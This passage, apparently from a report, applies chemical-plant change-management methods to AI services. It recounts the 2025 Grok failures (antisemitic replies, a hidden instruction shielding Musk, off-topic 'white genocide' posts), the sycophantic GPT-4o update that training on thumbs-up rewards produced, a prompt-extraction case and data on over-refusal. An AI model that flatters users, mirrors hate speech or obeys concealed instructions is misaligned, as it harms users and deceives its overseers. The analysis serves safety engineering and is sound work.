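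A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at spotting them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used a method that psychologists developed for studying perception. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

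where *z* converts a share into the matching position on the bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower *c* means that it is readier to refuse, whatever the request.

The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The wording had a much smaller and less consistent effect on *d′*, which depended mostly on the model. At these average values of *c*, a model with a *d′* of 2.4 would refuse about 74 per cent of unsafe requests and 4 per cent of safe ones under the answering prompt, and 82 and 7 per cent under the refusal prompt.

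Telling a chatbot to be more careful therefore has roughly the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold. It blocks more harmful requests but also turns away more harmless users. The evidence is thinner for the strongest models. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested ten open models on 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only about 30 each. They also compared whole prompts with different priorities, whereas operators often change a line or two.

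### Grok, July 2025

A few lines caused one of the best-known chatbot failures, which involved Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Grok replies publicly when users of the social network X tag @grok in a post. xAI had already blamed individual edits to Grok's prompt for two other episodes that year, in February and May.

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company edited the bot's public system prompt over the holiday weekend. The new text told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Users reported that Grok's answers had moved to the right, and in one answer it called electing more Democrats "detrimental" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward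 tilt*).

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made a separate change, this time to software upstream of the bot. The update caused the system to add retired instructions to the text that the model read. Users soon began collecting antisemitic replies. In one, Grok commented on a Jewish surname with a phrase from an antisemitic meme. Asked which historical figure would best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler, and it also called itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress wrote in their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 pm, some 16 hours after the update.

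xAI published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. A web page called *groks instructies* reproduces the technical part, including all eleven of the retired instructions. Most were dull. They told Grok not to include links, to make clear when it was guessing and to answer in the language of the post. To find the ones that mattered, xAI's staff used ablation, which means removing parts of a system and seeing how its behaviour changes. They identified three:

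- Grok was to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It was to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in its response.
- It was to reply just like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok in some cases to set aside its core values to give an engaging reply, and to reinforce whatever views a user had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to follow the tone of the post was especially harmful because Grok prioritized matching hateful posts over answering responsibly or refusing. Two of the three lines could appear in the prompt of any friendly chatbot.

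xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. Musk's own remarks that week fit this poorly. On 9 July he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, as Maginative (2025) reported, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI's first statement, on the evening of the shutdown, had also mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved", according to CBS News.

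The timing and the ablation are good evidence that the update set off the episode. xAI also deleted the instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. But none of the eleven lines mentioned Jews or Hitler. The hateful material came from users' posts and from what the model had learned in training, and a different model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler. So the weights seem relevant, though it would be odd to blame them for a failure that began with a software update.

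The weekend's public edits, which xAI left out of its explanation, complicate the matter further. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still permitted politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The worst behaviour stopped, but that doesn't clear the permission of blame, because Musk had replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the prompt and the model had both changed. A New York Times test suggests that prompt edits had a real but limited effect on Grok. By 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but those on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

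In its explanation, xAI wrote that it tests changes to the bot before releasing them, but the steps it described were for a new version of the model. Staff evaluate the model on its own, then connect it to the bot and run further tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour. xAI did not say whether the 7 July update to the upstream code went through the same steps. The members of Congress asked xAI whether it had followed a different process for that release. If only a new model set off xAI's full tests, the company's definition of a change was too narrow. Under Appendix C, a revision to a computer program would have counted as a change.

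A review might still have missed the danger if the reviewers had looked only at the code, or had read the eleven lines and found them harmless. It would have been more reliable to print the complete text that the model was about to read and compare it with the approved version. The comparison would have revealed the eleven extra lines without anyone needing to foresee their effect. A pre-startup safety review does something similar for a plant.

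### Sorting changes to an AI service

If an AI company reviewed every edit in full, its staff would soon work around the procedure. Appendix C suggests a way to avoid this. Operators may adjust a process freely within limits the company has already approved. An AI company could, for example, test a classifier at thresholds from 0.75 to 0.85 and let its staff change the setting within that range. The approval would lapse when the company replaced the model, because it applied only to the combination the company had tested.

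The table applies OSHA's distinctions to the parts of an AI service. In the table, a short checklist includes a quick comparison with the previous version, because the experiments give little reason to trust anyone's judgement of which changes are minor.

| Part | Exempt | Short checklist | Full review | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Reloading the current approved text | Factual updates, such as new opening hours | New or restored instructions on tone, refusals, sensitive subjects or how to treat users' posts | Wording shifts a model's readiness to refuse, and ordinary-looking lines misled Grok |
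| Classifier threshold | Moves within a range tested with the current model | A brief, small move to a stricter setting outside that range | A looser setting outside the range, or switching the classifier off | OSHA counts changes to alarms and interlocks, but allows adjustment within approved limits |
| Model weights | An exact copy, run with the same software | An 8-bit copy whose refusal rates match the original's | A 4-bit copy, any fine-tuning or a new model | Refusals can collapse while quality scores hold steady |
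| Surrounding code | Restarting the same version | An edit that leaves the assembled prompt, the routing and the classifier calls identical | Anything that alters what the model reads, which model answers or which classifiers run | OSHA counts program revisions, and xAI's update added eleven instructions |
| Staffing | Changes among staff who do not run, test or monitor the service | Replacing a tester with someone equally trained | Cuts to testing, monitoring or emergency cover, or contracting them out | Fewer people may be unable to carry out the existing procedures |

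## Reviewing the hazards of a change before it is made

The test and calculation behind the Baltimore plan gave the chemist and engineer a weak technical basis for adding water to the blocked reactor. They had done much less to assess how this would affect safety.

The technical basis for a change covers only its purpose, while the safety review covers whatever else the change might do. People who propose a change have usually thought hard about its purpose, so they are badly placed to judge its other effects. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* therefore describes the reviewers as qualified people who are normally independent of the proposer. The purpose and the other effects usually need separate tests. If a new language model writes better code than the old one, that is a good reason to release it but not evidence of how it treats a suicidal user.

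### What-if questions and HAZOP

Paragraph (l) does not specify a method for the safety review. Most companies use one from process hazard analysis, the study of a whole plant that another part of the standard requires. According to AIChE's *Understand Process Hazards to Manage Change Safely*, what-if analysis and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) are both common for changes.

A what-if analysis is organised brainstorming. The US Department of Energy's handbook on hazard analysis (DOE, 2004) describes a small team that works through a process from start to finish, asking questions that begin with "what if". For each question, the team writes down the consequence, the existing protection and any action needed. DOE's example is a system that feeds hydrogen fluoride, which is corrosive and poisonous, from cylinders to a reactor. The team asked what would happen if a cylinder corroded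 through. It recorded that the gas could kill a worker and that nothing on site would prevent the leak, and it recommended asking the supplier how it inspects cylinders. The team also asked what would happen if a cylinder contained something else. It recorded the consequence as unknown and recommended finding out.

A checklist is quicker, and it can help one plant learn from another's bad experience. DOE applied the same list to the hydrogen fluoride system and to one that adds chlorine to cooling water. One item was whether staff check each delivery. Staff at the chlorine system did, because the supplier had once sent a cylinder of phosgene, a poison gas. Staff at the hydrogen fluoride system didn't, because nothing had ever gone wrong, and the analysts suggested that they consider starting. But a checklist leaves out any hazard its writers have never encountered. The eCFR text of Appendix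 C adds that a checklist may miss the most recent changes to a process that has changed a lot. DOE also describes a combined method, in which the team brainstorms first and then uses a checklist to fill the gaps.

HAZOP is more systematic. The team divides the plant into sections, states what each section is supposed to do, and looks for ways it could do something else. To find these, it combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. The consultancy Primatech gives the example of an inlet pipe, where "no" and "flow" make "no flow". The team then lists the causes, consequences and safeguards for each combination.

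At Flixborough, "more pressure" would have been an obvious combination to consider for the bypass. The safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², so the team would have had to ask whether the bypass could withstand that pressure. Nobody at the works was qualified to answer, but the question might have led them to consult someone who was. Primatech warns that teams miss scenarios when they pick quantities from a standard list without thinking about what the section of the plant is for. A list of flow, temperature and pressure would not have led the team directly to the sideways force on the bellows.

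The guide words work well on a safety classifier. For "no score", reviewers ask whether the code blocks a message or lets it through when the classifier crashes. "More text" covers a message longer than the classifier can read, and "other language" covers a message in a language it wasn't trained on.

HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* cautions that a change can cause trouble in a distant part of the plant, so the team should consider the whole plant. It also cautions that a HAZOP identifies hazards without showing how likely they are, so the team may need further analysis to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

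### How much review a change needs

For a simple system, DOE's estimates for preparing, carrying out and writing up a checklist review total 10 to 20 hours. A what-if analysis takes two to four working days, and can take a month for a large process. Four days is too long for reviewing a new greeting in a system prompt. For most changes in plant areas outside the PSM standard, the fertiliser company Mosaic's *Hazard Analysis* (2024) recommends a middle course, a what-if analysis with targeted questions.

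AIChE's *MOC Hazard Review Level Determination* is a sample form for deciding how thorough a hazard review should be. It has five yes-or-no questions about the hazard, such as whether the change could make an accident more likely, and eight about the significance of the change, such as whether it alters a safety device or removes a layer of protection. A group is rated high if it gets two or more yes answers. If both groups are low, a discussion is enough. If one is high, a few people complete a what-if checklist. If both are high, a trained leader runs a fuller what-if analysis or a complete hazard analysis.

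The form would need new questions before an AI company could use it. The software update that set off Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 altered no safety device and removed no layer of protection, so it might well have scored low on significance. A better question for a chatbot would be whether the change alters the text the model is given or the behavior its training rewards.

HSE suggests that companies also consider the worst accident that the modification could cause. It wants a competent person other than the HAZOP chair to decide how much study a change requires. That seems sensible, since a busy chair has a reason to judge a change minor.

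### A worked example: raising a blocking threshold

The figures in this example are invented. A chatbot receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.8, which stops 99 harmful requests and 50,000 harmless ones a day. A product manager proposes raising the threshold to 0.9, which would reduce wrongful blocks to 10,000 a day but increase missed harmful requests from 1 to 5.

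On AIChE's form this is a high-hazard, high-significance change, because it weakens a safety device and makes harm more likely. Appendix C lists what a typical change form contains, and the operator might fill it in like this:

| Item on the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description and purpose | Raise the input classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, to turn away fewer harmless users |
| Technical basis | In tests on labelled requests, wrongful blocks fell from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent of harmless requests |
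| Safety and health | Detection falls from 99 to 95 per cent, so four more harmful requests reach the model each day, or 1,460 a year. Find out what kinds they are and whether the model refuses them without help |
| Operating procedures | Revise the support staff's instructions for users who complain of being blocked |
| Maintenance procedures | Repeat the tests whenever the classifier or the model changes |
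| Inspection and testing | Log requests that score between 0.8 and 0.9, and have staff read a sample every day |
| Piping and instrument diagrams | Update the diagram of the service with the new threshold |
| Electrical classification | Not applicable |
| Training and communications | Brief the support staff and the people who monitor misuse |
| Pre-startup inspection | Confirm that the live setting is 0.9 and that no other classifier has moved |
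| Duration | Permanent |
| Approvals | Operations, maintenance and safety, as OSHA suggests for significant changes |

The proposal looks excellent without the third row. Total mistakes fall by 80 per cent, from 50,001 a day to 10,005. If one wrongly blocked user in a hundred complains, complaints fall from 500 a day to 100, and the product manager can show colleagues the improvement by the end of the week.

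The additional harmful requests that get through would not appear on any graph. The people who send them don't complain, because they got what they wanted, and any harm they do may come weeks later and somewhere else. Random checks would hardly help. If staff read 10,000 randomly chosen unblocked requests a day, they would find a harmful one about every 200 days, compared with about every 1,000 days under the old threshold. After several months, they would probably have found nothing in either case.

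The inspection row deals with this. The change affects only requests that score between 0.8 and 0.9. There are about 40,000 of these a day, including the four extra harmful ones, so staff who read 10,000 a day would find about one. Logging requests in this range is easy if someone plans for it before the change.

The operator would be accepting one more missed request for every 10,000 wrongful blocks it avoids. Whether to go ahead also depends on how harmful the missed requests are. The change might be acceptable if they are for insulting jokes, but clearly not if they are for help with poisoning someone. DOE similarly says that a team should judge a plant accident by its likelihood and severity together, since a frequent water leak may need no action.

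What-if questions would bring out assumptions behind the figures. What if all four extra requests are in the same language, because the classifier scores that language badly? What if people who get through tell others which wording worked? If they did, harmful requests would rise above 100 a day, and the prediction of five misses would be too low.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update had passed a much longer review than any xAI described for Grok's July software change, but it made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable and flattering. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The main sources are OpenAI's explanation and a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

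OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made such updates. It had released five major ones since GPT-4o came out in May 2024. For each, staff tested many small adjustments to the training separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals covered qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users liked the answer. Their relative weights shaped the model's behaviour.

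The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

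Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this kind of training turns a mild preference into a strong habit. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward is higher by an amount *Δ* for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. In the simplest case, with no other differences in reward,

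odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(*βΔ*)

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes the model towards high rewards. If the model agreed 30 per cent of the time before and *βΔ* is 1, it will agree 54 per cent of the time afterwards. If *βΔ* is 2, the figure is 76 per cent. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps in reward were common and that the model's behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried. Their theory covers agreement with false beliefs, which is narrower than the flattery and emotional validation that GPT-4o's users saw.

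OpenAI then reviewed the combined model in several ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users, along with high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.
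- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them said that it felt slightly off.
- In an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new model seemed to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process.

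Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the A/B test compared a handful of the many candidate versions engineers had made. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reported that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to OpenAI's milder account, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Either way, managers knew that some of their expert testers had doubts, and they released the model because of the positive signals from users.

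The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found more serious behaviour, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

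It is hard to say how much harm the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but these cases were not confined to the few days when HH was in use. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects that included sycophancy.

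### Why the review failed

OpenAI's review would probably have satisfied most of paragraph (l)(2), because the company had a technical basis for each change, it tested for safety, and somebody authorised the release. The review failed because of what the reviewers looked for and how they weighed the one warning they received.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the test measured whether users were pleased, partly by counting the same thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The temperature sensor at Baltimore was falsely reassuring in a similar way, because it measured the temperature in the wrong place.

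In a what-if session on the new reward, reviewers would almost certainly have asked what would happen if users gave a thumbs-up to flattery. The question was foreseeable, since a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021 and Anthropic, a rival company, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Asking it would have revealed that OpenAI had no such test, though it was already developing one.

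The vibe check is harder to judge. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, thought the company's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns. OpenAI also concluded that it had made the wrong call. But a company that stopped every release because someone felt uneasy would release very little. Whether it was unreasonable to go ahead depends on how often such unease had proved justified before, which OpenAI's explanation doesn't report.

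OpenAI describes a choice between releasing the update and withholding it because of subjective impressions. It could also have delayed the release to test those impressions, by giving the old and new models a few hundred bad ideas and false claims and counting how often each model agreed. As with the 1998 accidents, nothing in the published accounts suggests an emergency that ruled out waiting.

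For a full hazard analysis, the PSM standard requires the employer to address the team's findings promptly, resolve its recommendations and document how. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines*, a training sheet based on AIChE guidance, similarly says that companies should track the points reviewers raise about a change and decide which ones need an answer before it goes ahead. "It feels off" would then have been an open item assigned to a named person, although a determined manager could still have closed it by writing that users liked the model. The training sheet also recommends that reviewers have access to the company's criteria for acceptable risk. If OpenAI had decided beforehand what would stop a release, it would have been harder to approve the model on the basis of good numbers.

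OpenAI's promised reforms went in this direction. It said that it would:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence and even when the A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process and improve its other tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

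OpenAI had not announced this update in advance, and it also promised to announce even subtle ones in future. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating. But in October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Targets like that one will put pressure on any review that can block a release.

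### Changes approved one at a time

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to a single cause, too much weight on the conversations that users liked. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that several changes may have combined to cause it. If so, reviewers could have correctly approved each change separately and still ended up with a bad model.

DOE recommends a grid with every substance in the plant along both sides, so that the team has to consider each pair. The grid records, for example, that ammonia and chlorine, each dangerous alone, can form an explosive together. An AI company could list its pending changes in the same way and ask how each affects the others. The thumbs-up reward and the memory feature would have been a pair worth checking, because OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. A grid of pairs can still miss an effect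 that needs three changes at once, so the company also has to test the final combination, as OpenAI did, though not for sycophancy.

Two changes that are each sound to approve can produce a bad result together, as the invented classifier can illustrate. Suppose a second classifier checks the chatbot's replies and misses 2 per cent of the harmful ones, and that the model answers every harmful request that reaches it. If one such request gets past the first classifier each day, a harmful reply reaches a user about once in 50 days. Raising the first classifier's threshold lets through five requests a day, so a harmful reply reaches a user about once in 10 days. Now suppose another team wants to relax the second classifier so that it misses 10 per cent. That change alone would also let a harmful reply through about once in 10 days. With both changes, it happens about every two days. Each team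 has approved a fivefold increase, but the combined increase is twenty-fivefold. The true figure could be worse, because a request that fools one classifier may be more likely to fool the other.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue that harm from AI systems can build up from problems that different people each considered minor. They adapted a method from safety engineering in which analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back, then look for gaps. A diagram of OpenAI's release process would have shown managers getting plenty of information about whether users enjoyed the model but very little about whether it told users the truth about their ideas.

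Changes also build up over time. GG, the version that OpenAI restored in April, dated from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. So GG was already too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. Even a good test for sycophancy would have understated the drift if staff had compared HH only with GG.

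Chemical plants have the same difficulty with small modifications, and the PSM standard requires companies to update and revalidate each hazard analysis at least every five years. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, a paper on the website of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, describes a version of HAZOP that concentrates on subtle changes that have crept into a process. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year, so an AI company would need to revalidate its analyses far more often. It could keep one old version as a fixed reference and compare every candidate with both that version and the model in use.

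## Who may authorise a change, and for how long

After a hazard review lists the risks and precautions, somebody has to decide whether the change goes ahead and, if it is temporary, when it ends. Paragraph (l) requires companies to settle both matters beforehand, but lets them choose the answers.

### Who should approve

More dangerous changes should need approval from more senior people, as the CSB advised after Anacortes and Baltimore. Under the industry guidance it quoted, whoever approves a variance also accepts the risk. A shift supervisor can reasonably accept the risk of a blocked drain, but not the risk of killing people nearby.

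The approver also has to be free to refuse. At Flixborough, the managers who agreed to the bypass were the people who most wanted the plant running again. In the invented example of the blocking threshold, raising the threshold would immediately improve the product manager's complaint figures, so someone responsible for safety should approve the change instead. Any colleague who didn't write the edit could approve new opening hours in a system prompt.

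Requiring executives to approve every change would not be safer. An executive who signs fifty changes a week will not read them, and few executives could judge from a prompt's wording what it might do. Senior approvers depend on the quality of the review done before a change reaches them, and their signatures can hide the fact that no review took place.

### Temporary changes that stay

OSHA warns in Appendix C, published separately as *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. It tells employers to set and monitor a time limit for temporary changes, because they otherwise tend to become permanent. Employers should also use the change procedure to make sure that equipment and procedures return to their original condition when the change ends.

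Temporary changes are easy to forget in software too. Casey Newton's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, in Platformer, describes Drew Breunig's review of the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude. Breunig found many "hotfixes", short passages that Anthropic had added to deal with problems after release. One told Claude that Donald Trump was president, because the model's training data ended in October 2024. That line is harmless, and a model trained on later data won't need it. Other patches have no obvious end. In February 2025, after Grok told users that Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI added an instruction that stopped it from commenting on such questions. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the company said a permanent fix would follow once it had found the cause. Unless someone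 sets a date for that fix, the patch can easily stay in place after the problem is gone.

A temporary change can end on a set date or when a condition is met, such as the arrival of a new valve or the next model update. An explosion at a Californian refinery shows why the condition may matter more.

### Torrance, 2015

The refinery, in Torrance near Los Angeles, belonged to ExxonMobil. This account comes from CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017). One unit made petrol by mixing heavy oil with a hot powdered catalyst. The powder circulated between a reactor full of oil vapour and a regenerator, where air burned off the carbon deposited on it. Exhaust gas from the regenerator drove a turbine called an expander, then passed through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with electrically charged plates. The plates spark in normal use, so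 oil vapour must never reach them.

On 16 February 2015 the expander vibrated so badly that the control system put the unit into a standby state called Safe Park. Oil vapour remained in a large distillation column connected to the reactor, and two barriers were supposed to keep it away from the air side. One was a plug of catalyst, held up by a closed valve below the reactor. The other was steam, which was meant to keep the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column.

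Operators failed four times to restart the expander, so managers wanted to look inside. Refinery rules normally required workers to seal the pipes with solid metal plates before anyone entered, but fitting one at the inlet meant removing a section of pipe. When ExxonMobil met the same problem in 2012, its engineers wrote a variance that let workers rely on closed valves at the inlet, with at least 2,000 pounds (900 kg) of steam an hour flowing into the reactor.

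The CSB found no calculation behind the figure of 2,000. The engineers had also agreed among themselves that the plug of catalyst was necessary, but in the variance they required only that the valve be closed. In 2012 the plug formed, engineers confirmed it from the pressure readings, and the job went safely.

Three years later, one manager showed the old variance to five others individually and asked for their approval. None of them considered whether the unit was still in the same condition. By then, six years of abrasive powder had worn about 16 square inches (100 cm²) out of the valve, which could no longer hold up a plug, and a leaking heat exchanger had roughly doubled the pressure in the column.

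On the morning of 18 February, workers found steam escaping from a pipe joint they had opened, a sign that the valve was leaking. A manager wrote in his notes, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The leak did invalidate it, but the work continued. To let the workers reach the joint, a supervisor had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour. The new flow was well above the approved minimum and slightly above the flow in 2012. But the column's pressure was now higher than the reactor's, so oil vapour flowed back through the worn valve towards the precipitator. Personal gas alarms began to sound at 8:07, staff started to evacuate at about 8:40, and the precipitator exploded at 8:48.

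Four contract workers were hurt while running away and needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks that contained hydrofluoric acid, which can kill at very low concentrations. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost Californian drivers an estimated $2.4 billion in higher petrol prices, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB's Top Torrance Recommendation Concerns Variances* (2017).

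A condition on the variance would have been better than an expiry date, which would have helped only by forcing somebody to write a new variance. If the engineers had written that the approval held only while the pressure readings showed a plug of catalyst, the manager could have answered the question by checking those readings. The instrument that had confirmed the plug in 2012 was still working in 2015, but nobody in management looked at it. The success of 2012 was also not good evidence for the steam figure, because the CSB could not tell from the data whether the steam pressure had been adequate even then, and the plug alone may have prevented an accident.

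The number of approvers was falsely reassuring. If five people each have an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they look independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 32. If each assumes that somebody else has done the analysis, five signatures may protect no better than one, or not at all. An operator told the CSB that he had asked whether the steam flow shouldn't be much higher, and his supervisor replied that the engineers had looked at it.

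The CSB recommended that a mixed team, including an experienced operator, meet to discuss each variance and refer disagreements to a higher level of management. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) records that ExxonMobil adopted the team review and also required the production manager's approval. The meeting is probably more useful than the approval, since production managers have their own reasons to want a quick restart.

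An AI company would repeat the Torrance mistake if it restored an old prompt patch, with its old approval, after replacing the model.

### Grok, February 2025

At Torrance, the managers obtained approval without a review. In two of the 2025 Grok episodes, according to xAI, someone changed the system prompt without proper approval.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it often named Musk. Then some of them noticed a new line in its instructions. Jackson (2025), in *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”*, reports that one user asked the bot to print everything it had been told to do when choosing sources for that question. Among its instructions was "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The same line appeared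 in the display of the model's reasoning, as Reason (2025) noted. The instruction didn't entirely work. In the archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok still called Musk a "notable contender".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the change on 23 February. In posts quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk "was not involved at any point" and that the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. When Euronews checked, Grok again answered "Elon Musk".

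According to a second account, in The Decoder, reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. Both accounts may be true, if the employee asked nobody about the line itself and a reviewer then skimmed a long list of edits. But they call for different remedies. Preventing an employee from publishing alone means requiring a second person's approval, while helping reviewers catch a single sentence means showing them prompt changes separately from everything else.

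Babuschkin also wrote that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see its prompts. He had a point, since a company that hid its prompts might never have faced the question. But customers caught the change only after it had reached them, and an inspector would not be satisfied with a chemical plant that relied on neighbours' complaints to find its modifications.

Grok lost its candour on one question in which its owner had a personal interest. Few companies would have a regression test for that, and a general quality score wouldn't have changed. But even a basic review would probably have blocked the line, because anyone who read it could see its purpose.

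The answers had changed again by April. The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 now both declined to name the biggest spreader, however the question was worded. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or another hidden adjustment, but it had no direct evidence, and different search results might also explain the shift. If its suspicion was right, approval rules that covered only the prompt would have missed the change.

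### Grok, May 2025

On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began to write about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The phrase refers to the false claim, often repeated by Musk, that the country's white farmers are the victims of an organised campaign of murder. Users who asked about HBO's new name, a baseball player's salary or a cartoon received comments on farm attacks and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true. Newsday (2025) reports that the reply began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial". When users objected, Grok sometimes apologised and then returned to the subject.

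The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI published its explanation late on Thursday. VentureBeat reproduces the whole statement, which makes these points:

- At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X.
- The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated xAI's policies and values.
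- The company had a code review process for prompt changes, and in this case it "was circumvented".
- xAI would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI named nobody. It did not write that an employee had made the change, although the promise to stop employees from doing so implies it. Newsday's report, from the Associated Press, states it as fact. The "rogue employee" of many later accounts comes from Grok itself, which used the phrase in a joking reply to a user. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) uses the word in its headline, but xAI didn't.

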